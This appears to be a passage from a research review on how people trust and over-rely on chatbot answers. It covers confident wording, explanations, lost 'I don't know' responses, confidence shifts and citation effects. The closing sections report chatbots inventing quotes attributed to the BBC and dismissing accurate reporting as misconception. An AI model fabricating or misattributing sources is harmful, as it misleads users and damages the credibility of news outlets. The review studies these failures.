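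Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, they estimated that a reader would follow a wrong answer in 11.7% of strongly worded replies in Japanese, compared with 7.5% in English. GPT-4o used strong wording less often in Japanese, so Japanese users are not necessarily misled more often overall. The calculation assumes that people are as likely to follow a strongly worded answer when it is wrong as when it is right, which is reasonable only if they can't judge the content.

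### When readers can judge the content

Tone seems to matter much less on topics many people know something about, such as heartburn and rashes. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) tested 115 people with 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten replies were right and five were wrong. Some were worded confidently and some tentatively, and seven carried a disclaimer. Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded and whether they would follow its advice, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for each exchange.

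| Advice | Number of exchanges | Sounded confident | Would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident wording | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right, tentative wording | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong, confident wording | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong, tentative wording | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Ratings of confidence barely depended on the wording. Participants seem to have described advice as confident when they found it believable. They were also more willing to follow the tentative wrong advice than the confident wrong advice, perhaps because some of the confident advice was absurd. One confident reply said that heartburn is never dangerous and should just be ignored, and only 11% of participants thought it was accurate. The most successful wrong reply, which was tentative, said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% thought it was accurate.

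The disclaimers had no clear effect. Depending on the exchange, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, compared with between 41% and about 88% without one. We can't use these ranges to separate the effect of the disclaimer from that of the medical complaint, since people are more likely to call a doctor about chest pain than about a rash.

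The design can't show what effect tone had either, because Denecke and Gabarron didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. They labelled the advice right or wrong themselves, without asking a clinician. The participants only said what they would do, which is easier than doing it while caring for a feverish child.

These results look inconsistent with those of Steyvers and colleagues, who found that tone strongly affected confidence. Two differences probably explain most of the conflict. First, Steyvers and colleagues used unmistakable statements of doubt ("I am not sure that the answer is A"), whereas a "probably" in the middle of a sentence is easy to miss. Second, people who have had heartburn can compare the advice with what they already know, but people who can't follow the physics can judge an answer only by its wording.

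### Explanations that persuade

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people spot wrong AI answers by giving them something to check. They used problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited people who had finished high school, and so could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

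The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw the model's *reasoning trace* (the text it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
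| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument in favour | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Both kinds of text raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points. Acceptance of wrong answers stayed the same with the trace and rose by only 4 points with the one-sided argument. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 4-point rise could easily be chance. Two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, but even that could be chance.

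The researchers define *false trust* as the share of a person's accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation and lowest, at 41%, in the group that saw arguments on both sides.

Participants' feeling that they understood how the AI reached an answer was a poor reason to accept it. After each problem, they said whether the text had helped them understand the AI's reasoning. They rated the one-sided arguments most helpful, at 83% of responses, although a different model had written these after the answer was fixed. The reasoning traces, which came from the model that answered, scored 57%. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

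Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people deal with AI errors while trying to get something done. Their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describes an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Readers can use a source to check an answer, whereas an explanation from the chatbot may only make the answer seem complete.

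### What overreliance looks like

Most of these experiments record one decision about a single answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) watched 77 people, mostly students, do longer tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, such as false admission prices and attractions that weren't in the city. They instructed the chatbot to defend these errors if participants questioned them.

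A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, from 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers compared the groups with how many errors had survived in people's work. Liu and colleagues found five behaviours that distinguished heavy overreliance from light:

- **Copying.** In the trip task, heavy overreliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Light overreliers did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
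- **Reading the task.** Some people read the instructions or the article carefully before doing anything else. This never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the survival task, heavy overreliers switched to the chatbot for each item they ranked, three or four times in ten seconds. Light overreliers read its reply and then ranked the items on their own.
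- **Editing.** When summarising, heavy overreliers scrolled around and pasted in long passages, while light overreliers clicked on particular places and changed the words there.
- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Some heavy overreliers paused for a long time, asked the chatbot a question and then adopted its answer.

The people who hesitated had noticed that something might be wrong, but they checked by asking the same chatbot, which had instructions to mislead them. Real chatbots don't have such instructions, but asking one to confirm its own answer is still not an independent check.

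These findings are all correlations. Better readers may be more likely both to study the task and to spot errors, in which case telling everyone to read the instructions would change little. The experiment also encouraged participants to rely on the chatbot. They had 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers told them to use the chatbot and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously.

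### Habitual users

Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, asked whether people who habitually depend on AI are worse at noticing its errors. In two experiments, 338 university students and 563 online workers saw a patient's hospital discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o. Participants were randomly assigned either an accurate AI version or one with altered medical details, in three places for the students and six for the workers. Half of the participants saw key passages in bold. Everyone rated their trust in the AI text from 1 to 5.

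A questionnaire measured *learned dependency*, the researchers' term for habitually turning to AI to solve problems and make decisions. In both experiments, people who scored higher trusted the AI text more, and their trust differed less between the accurate and altered versions. Each additional point on the five-point dependency scale narrowed that gap by 0.40 points among the students and 0.46 among the workers, and the bold type made no difference.

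The researchers randomised the errors and the bold type but not the dependency, so they can't tell whether dependency makes people less critical or less critical people become dependent. The measures also overlap. One statement in the workers' trust measure was "I trust AI tools", which a habitual user is likely to endorse regardless of the text they are shown. Among the students, the two questionnaires were so closely related that Ahmed and colleagues could not show statistically that they measured different things.

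Among the online workers, the accurate text scored only 0.20 points higher than the altered one at an average level of dependency. If that difference shrinks by 0.46 for each point of dependency, anyone more than about half a point above average should trust the altered text more. It is hard to imagine that people really prefer wrong medical instructions. More likely, some of the workers, who earned 50 cents each, agreed with every statement without reading closely, or the relationship doesn't follow a straight line. The finding had the same direction in both samples, but its size is doubtful.

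### Who is most at risk

People seem best protected from wrong AI answers when they can answer the question themselves. In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, participants said before each problem whether they knew the answer. When they said they knew it, 21% to 33% of the AI answers they accepted were wrong, depending on what they saw with the answer. When they said they had no idea how to solve the problem, 44% to 54% were wrong. People who can't check an answer also have the most reason to ask a chatbot.

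Feeling generally knowledgeable protects people much less. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who expected to do well in a subject were no better at judging the model's answers in it. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between trust in medical advice and age, gender, self-rated health literacy or having used a chatbot for medical advice before. The last result is compatible with the findings on learned dependency, because having asked a chatbot for medical advice once is very different from relying on one every day.

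The evidence on habitual users is only suggestive, and there is little evidence on age or gender. Most participants in these studies were students or online workers, and few were old or seriously ill.

### When following the chatbot is sensible

Someone who follows a usually reliable adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice. People accept a pharmacist's instructions without reading the clinical trials, and few would call them gullible if the pharmacist made a mistake. On this view, much of what researchers call overreliance is an ordinary consequence of delegating, and checking every answer would waste more effort than it saved.

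The objection is right under certain conditions. Let p be the chance that the chatbot is right about this kind of question, and q the chance that the user would be right without it. If she can't check, and either mistake would cost the same, she should follow the chatbot whenever p is greater than q. If she can check for certain at a cost c, and a wrong answer would cost her L, checking is worthwhile when

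(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time and checking an answer would take £10 worth of the nurse's time. If a mistake about a train fare would cost her £50, the expected loss from not checking is £2.50, so she should accept the answer. If a mistake about her notice period would cost her £2,000 in lost pay, the expected loss is £100, so she should check. Relying on the chatbot makes sense only if she takes the stakes into account and her estimate of how often the chatbot is right is roughly correct.

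Some of the evidence above supports the objection. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues would have done better to defer to the model on the exam questions where they rejected its answer. They were right on 33% of those questions, and the model was right on 39%.

Zhou and colleagues describe participants in the Marvin game as overreliant because, in the early rounds with the overconfident Marvin, they followed 81% of its emphatic answers when only 66% were right. But participants gained a point for each right answer they followed and lost one for each wrong answer, so following any answer that was more likely right than wrong would raise their expected score. Five of the emphatic answers were wrong, which at a 66% success rate implies about 15 in total. Following all of them would have scored 5 points, and the reported rates imply that participants scored slightly less. Unless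 they could tell which emphatic answers were wrong, they had almost nothing to gain by being more selective.

Participants who judged the exam answers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 greatly overestimated the chance that the answers were right, with calibration errors of 0.26 and 0.29. The choice of questions can't account for errors this large. The researchers deliberately chose a set with many uncertain answers, which could make a sensible user look overconfident. But GPT-3.5 got 55% of the chosen questions right, compared with 63% of the full exam collection, and PaLM 2 got 50%, compared with 51%. For trivia, the choice of questions is a much better explanation, because GPT-4o got 85% right in a broader sample and only 63% in the chosen set.

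In the study of discharge instructions, the correct text was on the same screen, so people who trusted the altered version just as much as the correct one could have checked it with little effort. But they had nothing at stake, and they only rated their trust.

To show that people were wrong to rely on a chatbot, rather than sensibly delegating to it, a study needs evidence of what they would have done without it. Liu and colleagues use the usual definition of overreliance, but they also quote a stricter one, which requires that the person would have chosen better alone. Their survival task comes close to meeting the stricter definition because participants ranked items both with and without the chatbot. Their summary and travel tasks had no such comparison, so someone who copied a false museum price from the chatbot might otherwise have found an equally false one on an old website.

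Participants also need a fair chance to learn how reliable the chatbot is. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong because, if an AI is nearly always right, people who accept everything will do well and their poor judgement won't show. But anyone who arrives with an accurate impression of a good chatbot will then look gullible. Researchers could avoid this by varying the chatbot's accuracy between groups, letting people experience it, and measuring whether they rely more on a more accurate chatbot. They could also vary the stakes and the effort needed to check answers, since someone who delegates sensibly should respond to both, whereas someone swayed by tone would not.

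Few researchers record whether people doubted an answer or tried to check it. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in their review. All examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine scepticism. None compares how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content, such as prices and medical doses, within one experiment. They also find too little evidence to say whether people scrutinise an answer from an organisation's chatbot less than one they find through an ordinary search.

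## Losing the option of saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on wrong advice ask people to accept or reject the chatbot's answer. In ordinary life, people can also decline to decide. A nurse who was passed over for promotion, for example, can admit that she doesn't know whether to resign, and keep working until she finds out why her manager chose someone else.

Suspending judgment is itself a decision, and it has a threshold. Suppose a right answer gains a person G, a wrong one costs her L, and declining to answer costs nothing. If p is the chance that her answer is right, answering pays on average only when

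p > L ÷ (G + L)

If the gain from being right equals the loss from being wrong, the threshold for acting is 50% confidence. The nurse would need to be more than 75% sure about the local job market before resigning if she stood to gain £2,000 by being right and lose £6,000 by being wrong. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to apply the same rule to language models. The threshold is lower when waiting also carries a risk, such as missing a vacancy that closes on Friday.

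The rule protects people from acting on a guess, but only if they notice that they are guessing.

### Six questions about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether having an AI answer available makes people less likely to decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers, and it was nearly always wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty.

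In Study 1a, participants with access to the AI could ask the live model each question. About 10% of requests failed, so in the later studies the researchers showed one of three recorded answers to each question, chosen at random. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as summaries now do above search results.

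| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

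The AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every comparison, whether people asked for its answer or not. It also replaced some right answers with wrong ones. In Study 3, without money, the share of wrong answers rose from about 40% to 88%. Nearly two thirds of that increase matches the fall in "I don't know" answers, and the rest matches the fall in right answers.

With nothing at stake, participants seem to have copied most of the answers they saw. They scored between 7% and 11%. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6% on average, because one of the three recorded answers about a cartoon turtle was "green", which the researchers accepted as right. That average would rise to 11% if everyone who read that the football team wore "white uniforms with dark blue trim" typed "white", which was also accepted.

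The marking probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy somewhat. When people were asked what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct. Someone guessing alone could get the point with that answer, but someone who copied "Fiat 500" from the AI could not.

### What the money did

Money helped only partly. In Study 2, where the researchers explained the payments once at the start, money made no significant difference to how often people declined to answer, but it did raise accuracy, probably because participants consulted the AI a little less. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, participants with access to the AI asked for its answer 4.5 times out of six on average, compared with 5.3 when no money was involved, and they declined to answer more often.

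Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but less so when AI was available. None of the three experiments confirmed this. In Study 3, money raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Percentage points may also understate the AI group's response, since its rate more than quadrupled from a very low start.

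The payments show what the lost caution cost. The accuracy figures are almost certainly shares of all six questions. If they were shares of attempted questions, anyone who declined all six would have no score, and only one of the 843 people in Study 3 lacks one. With money at stake, the outcomes per question were therefore:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% | −0.55 cents |
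| AI available | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% | −6.0 cents |

For the second row, the calculation is 10 × 0.160 − 10 × 0.762. Over six questions, the average loss is about 36 cents, compared with no loss for anyone who wrote "I don't know" six times. That loss is a little less than the 30 pence participants received for taking part.

Even without AI, people answered slightly too often. They were right on 45% of the questions they attempted, but the payments made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%. With AI, they were right on 17% of the questions they attempted.

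### A lower threshold or more confidence?

In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, average confidence was 30 and 28% of answers were right, so people had a fairly good idea of how little they knew. With AI, average confidence was 76 and 10% of answers were right. The comparison is slightly unfair because participants also gave ratings when they declined to answer, but those ratings can explain only a few points of the difference.

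Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. Their figures fit at least as well with the explanation that people kept the same threshold and wrongly believed they had passed it. With money at stake, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it. Someone who is 74% sure should answer under the study's payment scheme. Their mistake is about how reliable the AI is, and they may be just as willing to admit ignorance as before.

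The two explanations call for different remedies. If people overestimate the AI, showing them its error rate on such questions should make them say "I don't know" more often. If the mere presence of an answer lowers how sure they need to be before answering, they would keep answering even when they knew they were probably wrong. Researchers could test which explanation is right by measuring how sure each person needs to be before answering, with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

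They also argue that participants who followed the advice cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and anyone used to getting good answers about films from a chatbot had some reason to follow this one's advice.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer uncritically. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as with a calculator. Their three main experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar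 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o during each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short justification either way.

| | No AI | AI gave right answer | AI gave wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
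| Study 3, no reward (212) | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, money and feedback (238) | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The figures are the percentages of puzzles people solved, including those where they had access to the AI but didn't use it. In Study 1, they consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when its answer was right and 12% when it was wrong.

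In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. That is a large improvement, but they still did much worse with wrong advice than they did alone. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

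The term "surrender" implies more than Shaw and Nave could observe. Across the three studies, when people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they gave the same answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classified these cases as surrender. But many people would have reached that answer alone, and someone who had already reached it before asking the AI would still count as having surrendered.

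The group without AI, which solved 45.8% of the puzzles in Study 1, allows a rough correction. If the people who consulted the chatbot would have done equally well without it, the drop to 31.5% implies that wrong advice made them lose about 27 right answers per 100 consultations. They followed the wrong advice 80 times per 100, but in the other 53 cases they would probably have been wrong anyway.

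Confidence rose too, from 65% without AI to 77% with it, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Part of the increase was justified, because the AI was right about half the time, which brought average accuracy to roughly 51%, about 5 points above the group without it. But overconfidence still grew, from 20 points without AI to about 26 with it.

Shaw and Nave present AI as a "System 3", alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called Systems 1 and 2. According to Wharton Executive Education's summary (2026), they argue that System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two, which is far more than seven puzzles can establish. The experiments are also little help in understanding when people decline to answer, because Shaw and Nave didn't measure this, and wrong answers in Study 3 carried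 no penalty, so participants had no reason to leave a question unanswered.

### When advice makes people less sure

Advice can also reduce confidence. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each of 440 people talked briefly with another player, decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much they would get. They rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from AI, which the researchers had set above or below their own, and then predicted again.

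People's confidence in their predictions fell after the advice, and it fell most among those who rejected the advice. Among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those who were unsure moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those who were sure. Salvador points out that the experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall might have come from being asked twice.

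These results look opposed to those from the film questions and the puzzles, but a person who reasoned well could show both. Take a question with two possible answers. She gives her own answer a probability p, and believes that the chatbot is right with probability r. If the two judgements are independent and the chatbot agrees with her, her confidence should become

pr ÷ [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

If it disagrees, the probability of her original answer becomes

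p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

and she should switch when this is below one half. With r at 70%, the results are:

| Confidence before | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no idea) | 70% | takes its answer, 70% sure |
| 60% | 78% | switches, 61% sure |
| 90% | 95% | keeps her answer, 79% sure |

Most people asked the film questions probably had little idea of the answer, as in the first row, so advice made them more confident. In the money game, everyone had already made a prediction and then received advice that contradicted it. Those confident enough to reject the advice resemble the bottom row, where confidence falls most.

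The middle row resembles the results in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 81 people chose one of three diagnoses for a described set of symptoms, then heard a scripted AI recommendation. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed with them and barely changed when it disagreed. But they changed their diagnosis 46% of the time when it disagreed, compared with 1% when it agreed. Many evidently switched answers and felt about as sure as before, so average confidence alone doesn't show how much the disagreement affected their choices.

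*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly found that each additional point of initial confidence reduced the odds that a person would adopt conflicting AI advice by about 42%. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) showed 348 people advice from one, three or five AI models on tasks such as predicting a stranger's income. When the models largely agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused.

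So confidence depends on whether people meet disagreement, and an AI's error gives them no reason for doubt if nobody contradicts it. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on classifying news articles, participants were more confident with AI help whether or not the AI's labels matched the reference labels. When the two sets of labels diverged completely, participants' own agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%.

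The calculation also shows how a sensible person can go wrong. She may set r too high, as participants apparently did with the film questions, or treat a chatbot's agreement as independent when it isn't. The nurse's chatbot has only her account of her manager, so its agreement that he was disrespectful should hardly raise her confidence.

Being less sure isn't always an improvement. In forecasting experiments in *The confidence equation* (Journal of Management Studies), people lost confidence and went back to intuition when other data conflicted with the AI, yet those who moved further towards its forecasts made smaller errors. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports no significant change in confidence when people got AI help with parole decisions, although the study was small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

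### Beyond film trivia

The film questions are an extreme case because the answers, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, have little practical use, and 10 cents is a weak reason to think hard. The researchers also counted blank boxes and random typing as suspended judgment, so some of the people without AI may have been bored rather than careful. A bored person with AI could copy an answer instead.

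The model was also weak, chosen by Marcoccia and colleagues because it was easy to build into their survey. When they tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers were often correct, though none identified Monica's Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she had no car of her own, and Claude's was a different Toyota. With such models, most of the "I don't know" responses that people gave up on these kinds of questions would probably become right answers, which would be a gain except in the few cases where the user would have been better off staying unsure. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

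Confidence also rises in tasks other than trivia. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. In their second experiment, they randomly chose which of 300 people would see a GPT-4 plan from which they had removed a key step. Those who saw it became more confident in the AI and in their own planning. People who relied on the AI's plans wrote more detailed plans themselves, but often failed to notice what was missing.

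That is closer to the nurse's position, since a detailed plan for leaving a job can still omit the pension. But planning a retreat doesn't involve deciding whether to hold one. None of these experiments let people say "I don't know", spend two weeks finding out more and then answer, which is what suspending judgment would mean for her.

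## How chatbot errors affect trust in news outlets, experts and other sources

A chatbot's wrong answer can change what people think of other sources as well as the chatbot. Suppose the nurse's chatbot had linked to a local newspaper to support its claim that nearby hospitals were competing for staff. The link would probably have made the claim more convincing, even if the newspaper had never reported it. If she then found that no hospital was hiring, she might have thought less of the newspaper.

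### Citations that few people open

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make answers more believable. The 303 online participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website, which sent them to GPT-4 and showed at most three sentences of each answer. The researchers randomly gave participants answers with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. For some participants, the addresses were the top results of a Google search for the answer. For others, they were random addresses from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

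Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. People already trusted the answers a good deal without citations. One citation raised trust modestly, and five did not raise it significantly more. The answers weren't based on the links, even the relevant ones, because the website looked for them after GPT-4 had finished writing.

According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the analysis supports this less clearly. In the main regression, a citation added 0.39 points to trust and a random one took away 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 points over no citation. The only direct comparison of random citations with none is limited to answers whose citations people had checked. In that comparison, answers with random citations averaged 7.55, no higher than answers without citations.

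But the study's design gives a good reason to believe the claim. Participants moved the mouse over a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. On the rest, they saw the same small number whether the address behind it was relevant or not, so a random citation should have affected their ratings as much as a relevant one. Checking could explain the whole 0.27-point gap only if it lowered the ratings of the checked answers by nearly three points, and the ratings show no drop that large. Chance differences between the groups probably account for some of the gap.

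People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check what they distrust, but some may have lost trust because of what they saw. Checking here meant only seeing a web address, so people read a source for fewer than one answer in ten.

Outside the laboratory, people open sources even less. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* puts the number of searches at nearly 69,000. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's researchers as saying that people clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared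 with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

The 1% figure is reliable because it records what people did. The comparison between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret because Google decides which searches get a summary, and it may choose those that a couple of sentences can answer. Leaving a link unopened also doesn't prove that someone believed the summary. A person who wants to know how long a film lasts may not care enough to check.

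Survey figures for clicking on links are higher. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in the trade magazine Press Gazette, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure counts people, whereas Pew's counts visits, so someone who opens one link in fifty could truthfully answer yes in the survey and still fit Pew's data. ChatGPT users may also differ from people who were shown a summary by Google.

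*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey suggesting that trust in an AI answer depends on which news outlets it cites. Most of Ding's participants never saw where their random citations led, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two findings. When an answer includes "according to the BBC", readers can rely on the BBC's reputation without opening the source. Citations can also protect people, as they did in Sunnie Kim's experiment, but presumably only those who read them. For everyone else, the outlet's name makes even a wrong answer more credible.

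### False claims with an outlet's name on them

Chatbots often attribute claims to news outlets that never reported them. The main evidence is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries asked the free versions of four chatbots the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They called a problem "significant" if it could materially mislead the user.

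| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's results raised the overall figure to 45%; the other three chatbots averaged about 34%, and 18% for sourcing problems. The four differed much less on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

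Missing links and links to the wrong page are a nuisance, but they don't necessarily damage anyone's reputation. Other sourcing problems are worse. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a lewd joke from one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as serious reporting and linked to a Telegraph video. Asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity gave three "key quotes" with links to BBC articles. It had altered one, and the other two, including one attributed to the city council, appear to be made up. A reader who believed them would have been misled about the council as well as the BBC's reporting.

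The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, describes a case in which Perplexity found nothing about the alleged salute on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster. Perplexity concluded that, according to the broadcaster, there had been no salute.

Chatbots can also make people lose trust in accurate reporting. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. When Portugal's broadcaster asked why astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that the user had been confused by science fiction or misinformation. Finland's broadcaster got a very similar reply. The chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

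The 45% figure shouldn't be read as the chance that an ordinary news question gets a bad answer. The journalists asked the chatbots to use their own organisation's material where possible. Most users don't do this, and it gave the chatbots more opportunities to misattribute something to the organisation. The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting they were checking, so they knew the material well but also had a stake in the result, since broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences. And some of the questions were hard for anyone to answer in a few paragraphs ("Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"). Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

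The results are also old for this field. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o at the time. Significant problems had already become less common in answers to the BBC's own questions, falling from 51% of answers in December 2024 to 37% six months later, although the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots the first time and free versions the second. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer audits have looked at other failures. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

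Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested attribution more directly in March 2025. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each to identify the article, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, and usually gave no sign of doubt. Few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so this error rate doesn't apply to ordinary use either. But the correct answers were known, so the scoring didn't rely on journalists judging work that concerns their own employers.

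### Who gets the blame

The EBU study did not include readers, so it cannot show whether false attributions damage an outlet. The nearest evidence is a BBC survey of UK adults, summarised in the EBU report's foreword. In the survey, 42% said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. People held both the AI company and the news outlet responsible. Just over a third of respondents, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

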